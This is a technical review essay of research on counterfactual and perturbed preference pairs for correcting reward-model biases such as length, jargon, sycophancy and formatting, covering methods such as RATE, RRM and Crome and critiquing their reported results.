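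However, RATE can't remove an off-target change that reverses with the attribute. If raising accuracy adds 38 words and lowering it removes them, the two rewrites still differ by 38 words. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o was asked to make an answer's tone negative, and it changed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the claim. RATE would count the whole difference between the two rewrites as an effect of tone, although the edit also changed the facts.

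The rewriting instructions can fail too. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was meant to rewrite. When told to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and excluded datasets where the attribute didn't make sense.

RATE is a measurement method, but the same idea could improve training data. A developer could pair the two rewrites instead of an original and a rewrite, so that both texts reflect the editing model's tendencies. This requires a second rewrite for every pair, but two rewrites each for 25,000 film reviews cost only about $60.

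### Is the worse answer really worse?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the two-rewrite procedure to produce pairs in which one answer had more of a supposed fault: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per fault. The majority preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, the one with more jargon in 20.9%, and the more flattering one in around 50%. Reward models preferred the answer with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. A developer who labelled all these edits "worse" would have been wrong about a third of the time for length and most of the time for lists.

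The longer answers may have won so often because they contained more information. In a sample pair about exercise, the short version mentions reduced stress, while the long one adds details about 30 minutes of daily jogging or cycling and lower cortisol. The instruction was to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is hard to do except by padding.

The raters often disagreed. On the paper's measure, a unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so the result can't fall below 67%. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if they never called a tie, and about 71% if they called one a third of the time. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so agreement on both was close to chance. Agreement was higher, at 85.7%, for vagueness, which the researchers rated themselves.

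Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty in their training data. They add the fault to an answer that had already lost and label the result as worse than the original winner. That label is more likely to be right, because the losing answer was judged worse even before the fault was added. But the two answers also differ in many other ways, so the pair doesn't isolate the fault.

### Who should check the edits?

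Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement. At that rate, three judgements on each of 600,000 edits would cost $1.8 million, so developers use a language model for most checks, either a second one or the one that made the edits.

In *Truth or Twist*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared how 15 judge models and 90 people assessed edits meant to change a text's correct label, for instance from a positive review to a negative one. Five language models made the edits. People found that only 42–73% of the sentiment edits had worked, depending on the editing model and method. The judge models usually accepted more. In the worst case, Llama 3 70B accepted 86% of its own edits, while people accepted 42%. Mistral-Large, from a different developer, accepted 74% of the same edits.

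For pairs of sentences where one may imply or contradict the other, the judges made the opposite error and rejected good edits. People accepted every edit, but the judges accepted only 38–86%. Each wrong rejection wastes a fraction of a cent, which is less harmful than accepting a bad edit and putting a wrong label into the training data.

Judges unrelated to the editing model and without extra training on the task agreed with people most often. Judges with that extra training were better at the task but worse at checking edits. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Each human figure comes from only 45 edits, so it could be off by about 14 points. The editing models also date from 2024. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model approve its own edits, and to have people check at least a sample of what any judge accepts.

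Some edits can be tested by running them. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a system that makes practice tasks for coding models by putting bugs into working software. It keeps a candidate bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. Only 13.18% of candidates qualified under the least productive method, which undoes past improvements to the code. Labelling all of that method's candidates as worse code without running the tests would have left most of the labels with no evidence. In robotics, researchers can replay an altered movement to see whether it fails, as a later section describes.

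A failed test is good evidence that an edit damaged the code, so running the code can help confirm "worse" labels. Passing is much weaker evidence for a tie, because tests can miss faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites written by language models caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. Running the code also can't check attributes such as clarity, which have no outcome to test.

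### Traces of the editing model

Suppose a language model adds flaws to good answers, and every edited answer is labelled worse than its original. Whether the model edited an answer then perfectly predicts its label, so a reward model could learn to recognise the editor's style instead of the flaws.

That style is easy to recognise. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can tell which model wrote a text even after another model has paraphrased it or translated it into Chinese. Their accuracy dropped sharply on summaries of the text but stayed well above chance. Asking a second model to paraphrase the edits is therefore unlikely to remove every trace of the first model's style.

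Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs that training does pick up such differences. They used DPO to train six language models on 10,000 safety-related prompts. When GPT-4o wrote all the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote all the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. But the resulting models complied with harmful requests more often than models trained only on their own answers, ranked by a reward model. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin.

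These were complete answers by different authors, so they probably differed more in style than the answers in a perturbed pair. The result doesn't prove that style alone caused the harm, but it fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that, in one dataset, authorship was the strongest predictor of what reward models memorised.

The training pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* have the same weakness, because GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer. In the paper's test pairs, GPT-4o rewrote both answers, so a reward model couldn't do well on them merely by penalizing GPT-4o's style.

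Using both upgrades and degradations, as Srivastava and colleagues do, largely avoids the problem. In the three-weight model, we can add a fourth feature that equals one if the editing model rewrote the answer. An accuracy upgrade then has a difference of +1 in both accuracy and the new feature, while a degradation has +1 in accuracy and −1 in the new feature. Starting from zero weights, a training step on both adds 1 to the accuracy weight and nothing to the new feature's weight. But this cancellation depends on having similar numbers of upgrades and degradations, and on the editor leaving the same trace in both. If it writes fluently when improving an answer and clumsily when damaging one, the reward model can still learn to penalize the clumsiness.

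Inserted flaws may also differ from the ones that language models produce on their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) put artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks, and models that noticed their own mistakes often repeated them. It worked less well on the models' own errors than on inserted ones, even when the inserted errors covered the same kinds of mistake. A reward model might do better, since it scores answers rather than correcting reasoning, but to find out we would have to test it on flaws that models produced themselves.

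## What happens when known biases are targeted one by one?

The most direct way to use edited answers is to pick a known bias and add pairs in which the answer that shows it is the worse one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five biases: length, structure (lists and bullet points), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness. They trained separate models to counter each bias.

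### Comparing the models with people

The researchers tested length, structure and jargon with real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Testing sycophancy requires questions that express an opinion, so they generated some, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They tested vagueness with questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the rewritten answer pairs that people had judged (see the previous section).

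Skew is the share of pairs in which the biased answer wins. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. (The word usually refers to probabilities that don't match how often things happen, but here it means plain disagreement.) Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the biased answer in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

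$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

A good reward model has miscalibration near zero and the same skew as people. Matching people's skew isn't enough. If people prefer the longer answer in 30 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in a different 30, their skews are equal but they disagree in 60 pairs.

Before any extra training, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. For structure, they disagreed with the majority in only 12.6% of pairs.

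The reward models also chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, so they had no excess sycophancy to remove. Three chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tried their repair only on the reward models.

To find the source of the biases, researchers examined 2,500 of the pairs that the reward models had learned from. When only one answer in a pair had a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* argues on theoretical grounds that models learn such attributes either because chosen answers have more of them on average or because the attributes correlate with real quality. But the imbalance in the data doesn't predict which biases cause miscalibration. Structure had a larger imbalance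 than jargon and the lowest miscalibration of the five biases, because people in the test also liked lists.

### What the added pairs teach

Each training pair consists of the original chosen answer and the rejected answer with the bias added. The researchers used only original pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. They made 1,000 training pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon (plus 250 ordinary examples to keep the mixture natural), and 500 for sycophancy.

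The responses in such a pair differ in more than the bias, and the reward models' earlier training data included the original version. The models could therefore often rank the new pair correctly without changing how they treat vagueness.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives 2 points per unit of general quality and 0.5 points per unit of vagueness, so it slightly favours vague answers. In the added pair, the chosen answer is one unit better and the rejected one is one unit vaguer. The model already scores the chosen answer 1.5 points higher, so one training step, with the same step size as before, lowers the vagueness weight only from 0.5 to 0.32. The step also has the unintended effect of raising the quality weight by 0.18. If the two answers had differed only in that unit of vagueness, the model would have ranked them wrongly, and one step would have lowered the vagueness weight to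 −0.12.

So the reward model learns slowly from the mixed pair. After four steps the vagueness weight is below zero, and it keeps falling with no natural stopping point. This is fine for vagueness, since vague answers are worse, but not for lists, which people often want. Every added structure pair puts the list in the losing answer, which reverses the imbalance in the original data and makes it more extreme.

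### Results

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Results varied widely across the five biases.

Miscalibration is the sum of two error rates, so we can also split the errors by direction. A wrong preference means that the model picks the biased answer when people don't, and a wrong rejection is the opposite. The model's skew minus people's skew equals the rate of wrong preferences minus the rate of wrong rejections. Since people's skew stays fixed, the change in wrong preferences is half the sum of the changes in miscalibration and the model's skew, and the change in wrong rejections is half their difference. The last two columns give these changes, rounded to whole percentage points.

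| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Wrong preferences | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −26 | +4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −21 | +4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −9 | +6 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) | −2 | +6 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) | −3 | +7 |

Skew fell for all five biases, so the training reduced the models' preference for each one. But wrong rejections also rose for all five. The models seem to have learned a general penalty for each bias that depends little on whether the penalty is warranted.

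Jargon is the clearest case. After training, the models chose the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did, but they still disagreed with people in at least 33% of pairs. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 22% of pairs would disagree in about 34%, and one that never picked it would disagree in only 21%. The training corrected how often the models preferred jargon. I can't judge individual cases from these averages, but they give no sign that the models learned which questions call for technical language.

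The baseline is also the same models before the extra training, so part of the change could come simply from training on more data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of training pair and adds a control model trained on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

### Was it overcorrection?

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the worse results for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The models initially favored neither more than people did, so a penalty could only move their preferences away from people's. This explanation fits the structure results well. The models' skew toward structure fell from 89.5% to about 80% while people's stayed near 90%, and most of the new errors were wrongly rejected lists.

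Overshooting doesn't fully explain the rise in wrong rejections, because they also rose for length, where even after training the models still favoured longer answers more than people did. A general penalty produces some wrong rejections wherever people sometimes prefer the "biased" answer, and it helps overall only if it removes more wrong preferences than it adds wrong rejections.

The sycophancy result is hard to interpret. The human raters agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so their 50% skew may mean they had no real preference. Any model would disagree with random ratings about half the time, and 40.6% and 44.4% are both fairly close to that. The training pairs may also not have matched the test. The researchers looked for already sycophantic answers by searching for exclamations such as "Great question!", but the test was about agreeing with users' opinions.

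Both increases could also be chance. The 95% interval for the change in miscalibration is −5 to +15 points for structure and −11 to +19 for sycophancy. The improvement for length is just as uncertain (−18 to +11), so miscalibration clearly changed only for jargon and vagueness. These intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

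A developer could avoid some of this by first checking whether a model rewards an attribute more than people do, and then penalising it only where it is out of place. Bharadwaj and colleagues already had GPT-4o record whether each question asked for a list. Tie pairs could also be used for an attribute like structure, since they stop changing the model once it scores both responses equally.

### Separating length from content

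Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, target only length bias and try to isolate it with two kinds of edit. One changes an answer's length but keeps its content, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other changes the content, for instance by replacing facts, but keeps the length roughly the same.

The experiment started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won, and GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 edited comparisons. A reference model scored the two original answers in each pair, then scored them again after the length of one was changed. A pair counted as length-biased if more than half of these changes reversed the model's preference, which happened in 47.4% of cases.

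Suppose the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been cut to B's length. The training data then ranks B above the shortened A, and ranks A above a version of A with the same length but worse content. The final set had 412,286 pairs, split about evenly between the two kinds.

The design is cleaner than adding a fault to an answer that had already lost, but the labels have problems. The label that B beats the shortened A comes from the reference model, not a person, and in the original data the longer answer had won. The paper names OpenLLaMA-3B, a general language model, as this reference. Without prior training on preferences, its scores would be close to arbitrary.

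The "worse content" label is doubtful too. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the original answer discusses a musician's albums. One edit changes "fourth studio album" to "fifth" and the 1970s to the 1980s, which is a sensible way to make an answer less accurate. Another edit, called "elaboration", adds the names of two hit singles, which arguably makes the answer better.

A classifier checked whether each edit had kept or changed the content as intended, and it passed about 99% of them. But the researchers had trained it on these same edits, labeling each with its intended type, so it would tend to pass an edit that failed in a way common among edits of its type.

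### From a preference for length to guessing

To measure length bias, Kim and colleagues used Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer. An existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B ranked only 24.9% of them correctly. After training on the new pairs, it reached 49.3%, and a second model, trained from OpenLLaMA-3B itself, reached 50.8%. Updating only a small set of added parameters had no effect (24.8%).

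A model that always prefers the longer answer would score 0% on this test, one that always prefers the shorter would score 100%, and one that guesses would score 50%. The training therefore removed most of the preference for length, but the result is no evidence that the model now judges content instead. The test also leaves out every case in which the longer answer was better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two other methods of correcting length bias more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer.

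The general tests point the same way:

| Test (score from guessing) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average (50%) | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, chat (50%) | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety (50%) | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality (25%) | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics (25%) | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions (25%) | 27.5% | 19.7% |

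The trained model's RewardBench results are more balanced across categories, as Kim and colleagues say, but all four scores are within three points of the 50% expected from guessing. On RewardBench 2, the paper reports an average of 25.0% for the original model and 27.6% for the trained one. However, the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, so the trained model's average is 1.7 points lower.

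The main improvement was in factuality, which rose by almost ten points, while scores for mathematics and precise instructions fell. Many of the content edits replaced facts, so the model may have become more sensitive to the kind of flaw that its new pairs contained. This is only weak evidence because the starting model was so poor. Good reward models average above 80% on the same benchmark.

The repair still helped when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot. With the original reward model, the chatbot's answers averaged 2,048 in length and won 28.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a reference chatbot, LLaMA-2-7B-chat. With the two repaired models, the answers averaged about 1,100 in length and won 30.7% and 32.6%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 36.1% and 37.2%. Most of the gain depends on this adjustment, but the answers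 did not get worse when they became about half as long. Against the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found a smaller rise in the adjusted win rate, from 7.1% to 12.5%.

### Effects on the other biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. Except for vagueness, these reductions are close to those of the separate models, which used more pairs per bias, so the three repairs don't seem to interfere with each other.

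That could mean that pairs about one bias help with another, or just that 500 pairs work nearly as well as 1,000. We can't tell which from the published results, because they include each model's performance only on the biases it was trained against. Nobody reports whether training against jargon also weakened the model's preference for vagueness, or whether the combined model's scoring of lists and flattery changed. The researchers already had five sets of trained models and five sets of test pairs, so they could have tested every model on every bias without collecting new data.

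The missing results matter because repairing one bias could make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias can shift the pressure of later training onto others. It identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence, neither of which Kim and colleagues measured, as the most likely substitutes for length.

Researchers also keep finding new biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and toward the order of the answers, neither of which was among the five biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues had targeted.

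## How do methods based on a causal graph avoid listing every bias?

Targeting biases one by one only works for biases that somebody has already noticed. Another approach starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The graph separates the things that should affect an answer's score from everything else. The developer then makes training pairs that vary the things in the second group without having to name them. The methods RRM and Crome both work this way, but they separate the two groups differently.

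### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

The graph in RRM, by Liu and colleagues, has two routes from a pair of answers to the preference label. One goes through how well each answer serves the prompt. The other goes through "artifacts", which are features that depend only on the answers, such as length, bold type, emojis and stock openings. The aim is a reward model that artifacts don't influence. Nobody has to list them, since any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt counts as one.

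The method therefore changes the prompt. It takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and borrows the four answers that belong to two other, randomly selected prompts. Six answers can form 15 pairs:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers belong to the prompt | 1 | As in the original data |
| One belongs, one is borrowed | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
| Both are borrowed | 6 | Tie |

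A long answer that won under its own prompt now loses under other prompts, so its length and all its other features also appear in losing answers. In the original data, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. After the additions, the lengths of winners and losers were much closer to balanced.

Adding fourteen pairs for each of the 700,000 originals would create 9.8 million extra pairs, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues had an ordinary reward model predict the labels of a random half of these, and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept about a third of that half, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs, including the originals.

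They also tested the method on a planted artifact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers and trained both an ordinary reward model and RRM on the modified data. When each model picked the best of several answers, RRM was less likely to pick one with the planted opening. A similar test with a planted emoji gave the same result. The method had no information about either artifact, so it can reduce some biases that nobody listed.

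### Why borrowed answers mostly teach relevance

The three-weight model from earlier shows what the borrowed answers contribute. Suppose training on the original data gives weights of $(0.77, 0, 0.77)$ for relevance, accuracy and length, and we then add two pairs in which an on-topic answer beats a borrowed one. The on-topic answer is one unit longer in the first pair, so $d = (1, 0, 1)$, and one unit shorter in the second, so $d = (1, 0, -1)$.

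The model already gives the right answer an 82% chance in the first pair but only 50% in the second, so the second pair has more influence. One training step on both pairs changes the weights to about $(1.45, 0, 0.45)$. The relevance weight almost doubled and the length weight fell by about 40%, but the accuracy weight is still zero. A model can rank every such pair correctly by checking whether the answer is on topic, so it doesn't learn from these pairs to distinguish a correct on-topic answer from a subtly wrong one.

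The RewardBench results fit this. Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15% for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on hard chat and from 78.54% to 83.90% on safety, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less there. That would explain why the method didn't improve reasoning accuracy, but not why accuracy fell.

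Liu and colleagues offer a better explanation when they discuss a smaller model, whose reasoning score also fell. They suspect that reasoning and safety are partly independent of the prompt. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous, and an arithmetic error is wrong, whatever the prompt. RRM's definition counts both flaws as artifacts. RRM can therefore label a safe and an unsafe borrowed answer as a tie, or declare an unsafe answer the winner because it belongs to the prompt and its rival doesn't. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for safety and propose filtering out such pairs, using written rules about safety, style and factuality if necessary, but those rules would be a list, which the method was supposed to avoid.

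### Crome: listing the qualities instead of the biases

Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, does use a list, but of quality attributes. There may be only a handful of things that make an answer to a particular prompt good, while the number of spurious attributes is practically unlimited. The graph says that the true reward $R^*$ depends on the prompt $Q$ and the answer's quality attributes $C(A)$, and on nothing else:

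$$R^* = f^*(Q, C(A)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A)$$

The second statement means that once we know the prompt and the quality attributes, the spurious attributes $SP(A)$ give no further information about the reward. Length may still correlate with quality, but it has no influence of its own on the reward.

The graph also assumes that the link between quality and reward would stay the same if different people wrote and rated the answers, while the links between spurious attributes and reward might change. Quality and spurious attributes may influence each other, which is how the off-target changes described earlier arise.

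The first assumption is nearly true by definition, since anything that affects the true reward counts as a quality attribute. In practice, it is hard to decide which attributes those are. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as a standard example of a spurious attribute, yet "format" is one of the five quality attributes in their global-warming example. These can both be right because the user in that example asked for a table, but somebody then has to sort the attributes into quality and spurious again for every prompt.

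It is harder to defend the assumption that the link between quality and reward is stable. In one of the paper's failure cases, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark's preferred answer is a refusal, but Crome and both comparison models gave a higher score to the answer with a draft and some disclaimers, which many people would also prefer. When raters disagree about what makes an answer good, a new set of raters can change the link between quality and reward, and there is no single true reward to recover.

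### From 60,000 pairs to 1.26 million and back

The oracle model is Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. As in the global-warming example, it names five quality attributes for each prompt and edits both original answers along each one, which makes ten perturbed pairs. Before editing, it lists five things that would raise or lower each attribute, to guide the edits.

Ten tie pairs come from attaching two answers to an unrelated question. In one example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, and one is more detailed. The new question asks about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data over cables. Both answers are equally useless for this question, so the label is a tie. This is close to RRM's pairs of borrowed answers, except that Crome also uses the edited answers. This step needs no further editing, so a paraphrase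 can't accidentally change the quality.

Counting the original, each pair becomes 21, so the 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, become about 1.26 million. The pass/fail check and a filter then cut the total to about 210,000, or 3.5 times the original size, keeping about one in eight of the added pairs.

The filter uses the same 0.2 threshold as RRM's. If the label says that an edit made the answer worse, the filter keeps the pair only when an ordinary reward model gives the unedited answer less than an 80% chance of winning. However, this rule tends to preserve mistakes. When an edit has failed and the label is wrong, a decent reward model's prediction will disagree with the label, so the filter keeps the pair. If 5% of the added labels are wrong, and the filter keeps all of those but only one in eight of the correct ones, wrong labels will make up 30% of the added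 data. That is a worst case, but it suggests that people should check a sample of the edits after filtering as well as before.

Training minimises one loss over everything that remains:

$$L = -\sum_{\substack{\text{original and}\\ \text{perturbed pairs}}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie pairs}} L_{\text{tie}}(D)$$

Here $L_{\text{tie}}$ is the tie loss from earlier, $D$ is the score difference within a tie pair, and $\lambda$ is the weight on ties (1 in these experiments). The plus sign before the second sum corrects the misprint mentioned earlier. The oracle's importance weights don't appear in the loss, so a pair about conciseness (weight 0.1) counts as much as one about accuracy (weight 0.3).

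### What a tie under an unrelated question can teach

An accuracy edit might also make the answer longer, giving $d = (0, 1, 0.5)$. If the same two answers were then attached to an unrelated question and labelled a tie, training on them would lower the accuracy weight as well as the length weight. In the three-weight model, this would undo some of what was learned from the original edit.

A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that accuracy only counts in an answer that addresses the question. Under the unrelated question, the difference in accuracy then no longer matters, and the tie label applies only to the remaining difference in length, $(0, 0, 0.5)$. If this works, Crome can correct for the off-target changes in its own edits without anyone having to identify them.

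But the model could also learn to reward length only in answers that address the question. That would satisfy every tie pair but leave the length bias intact when both answers are on topic, as they usually are. Srivastava and colleagues give a similar example, in which the ties teach a model that has learned to reward bullet points to reward them only when the content is relevant. RRM's ties also allow this, although its other pairs, in which a relevant answer beats a longer irrelevant one, partly prevent it.

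Their results on length suggest that training mostly avoids the loophole. RewardBench has 1,105 pairs in which the right answer is at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the wrong one. The untreated reward model got 65.25% of these right, RRM 68.60% and Crome 83.08%. Crome's lead over RRM was slightly larger when the minimum difference was 100 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from better judgments about safety rather than a weaker length bias, since a refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. Splitting the results by type of question would show how much.

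The edits also seem to favour long answers less than the global-warming example suggested. Across the dataset, length differences are generally closer to zero in perturbed pairs than in the original pairs, with no shift towards longer winning answers.

### Results on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on Gemma-2-9B. The Bradley-Terry kind scores each answer separately, as described at the start. The pairwise kind reads both answers together and predicts which is better. The figures are averages of three training runs:

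| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untreated | 81.22% | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54% | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84% | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |
| Bradley-Terry, untreated | 79.14% | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.46% | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% |
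| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.46% | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% |

RRM's scores differ from those in its own paper because it had different training data here. Crome has the highest average for both kinds of model, and its averages varied little between runs. Most of its advantage comes from safety, where it beats RRM by 12.44 points with the pairwise model and 10.92 with the Bradley-Terry model.

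In one example, Crome made a finer distinction than relevance. The prompt gives a list of fruit that includes apples and oranges twice, and asks for it in alphabetical order. The untreated model and RRM both preferred an answer that dropped the duplicates, while Crome preferred the one that kept them.

On the hard chat part of RewardBench, though, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome scored 3.32 points below RRM, a gap several times the variation between runs. Across three base models and both kinds of reward model, Crome did worse than RRM there in three of six comparisons. Many of the wrong answers in that part respond to a slightly different request, so rejecting them requires judging relevance, which RRM's borrowed answers train well.

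Crome also did not improve accuracy on unseen pairs from UltraFeedback. The pairwise version scored 74.02%, compared with 74.55% for the untreated model. We'd expect this if part of the untreated model's accuracy came from shortcuts that work only in UltraFeedback, but a half-point difference is too small to prove it.

### Which parts of Crome do the work?

An earlier section gave the average results for edited pairs with and without various kinds of tie. The averages hide a pattern that appears when we split them by section. These are percentage-point differences from RRM for the pairwise model:

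| Added to the original data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 |
| Plus ties under an unrelated question | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 |
| Plus paraphrase ties | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 |
| Plus ties between an answer and a rival rewritten to match its quality | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 |
| Plus a mixture of unrelated-question and quality-matched ties | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 |

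The gains in safety and reasoning come from the edited pairs and hardly depend on the ties, while the gain in hard chat comes mostly from the ties. With edited pairs alone, the model scores about 65% on hard chat, barely above the untreated model's 63%. It reaches RRM's level only when ties under an unrelated question are added, a method Crome shares with RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether Crome does better only because more money is spent on it. Its edits cost about $120, compared with roughly $300 for training RRM, so they gave RRM extra preference data to offset the cost of the edits. RRM's average score rose only from 82.53% to 82.76% with 25% more data, and to 82.55% with 50% more. Crome still scored about 86% when they cut its data by a fifth or a third.

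Crome's lead over RRM shrinks when the original data is better. In another experiment, the researchers started from 20,000 prompts in the stronger Skywork preference dataset. The four section scores then averaged 85.4% for the untreated model, 88.6% for RRM and 90.4% for Crome. Crome led RRM by 1.8 points, down from 5.3 with UltraFeedback, and by only 1.2 points in safety. This suggests that much of the benefit with UltraFeedback came from adding safety information that better preference data already contains.

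It is less clear how the edits add that information. The researchers found refusals of dangerous requests in 21.33% of the upgraded answers and 17.22% of the original chosen answers, and they present this as proof that the edits can adjust behaviour on unsafe prompts. But the standard deviations are 13.28 and 9.48 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Another experiment replaced the oracle's attributes with the same five for every prompt: emojis, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. Srivastava and colleagues report a significant drop in performance. Their chart shows an average difference of 4.6 points but doesn't label the comparison. The variant scored about 83.2% if that is Crome's lead over it, or about 85.8% if it is the variant's gain over the untreated model. Either way, the variant beat the untreated model's 81.2% despite being trained on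 edits to mostly superficial attributes. This may be partly because fluency is arguably a real aspect of quality.

This experiment changed two things at once, because the five attributes were both fixed and mostly spurious. A fixed list of good attributes, such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and safety, would have been a more useful comparison. If that list did as well as Crome, developers would not need to ask an oracle about each prompt, and they could see and correct the whole list.

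### Is Crome just copying the oracle?

The reward model gets worse when the oracle is weaker. When Gemma-3-27B named the attributes and wrote the edits, the reward model averaged 85.15% on RewardBench, which cut its lead over RRM by about half. On hard chat it scored 68.75%, below RRM's 72.04%.

To test whether the method only transfers the oracle's opinions, the researchers asked each oracle to judge the RewardBench pairs directly:

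| Section | Gemini as judge | Crome with Gemini | Gemma as judge | Crome with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.96% | 87.90% | 82.96% | 85.20% |
| Chat | 93.58% | 97.49% | 93.85% | 97.21% |
| Hard chat | 69.08% | 72.70% | 66.45% | 68.75% |
| Safety | 86.28% | 86.96% | 86.08% | 83.51% |
| Reasoning | 90.91% | 94.55% | 85.45% | 91.13% |

Both reward models beat their oracles on average, so Srivastava and colleagues conclude that Crome does more than copy the oracle. This is plausible because an oracle can create a flaw that it might miss as a judge. When it deliberately puts a false claim into an answer, the label is known in advance.

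But the comparison isn't quite fair to the oracles. The reward models had also learned from 60,000 preference labels that didn't come from the oracles, and the oracles judged without their own lists of attributes, though the lists might have helped them. A stricter test would ask each oracle to name its five attributes first and then judge each answer by them.

Copying the oracle also seems to explain the safety scores better than it explains the averages. Crome improved most over the untreated model on safety, where its score is less than a point above Gemini's and 2.6 points below Gemma's. The oracle's safety judgments may therefore limit how much the method can improve.

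### Has the list moved into the oracle?

Crome needs no list of biases, but it depends on a list of qualities that the oracle writes for each prompt. If that list varied a lot between oracles, the choice of oracle would largely determine which flaws the reward model learned to detect.

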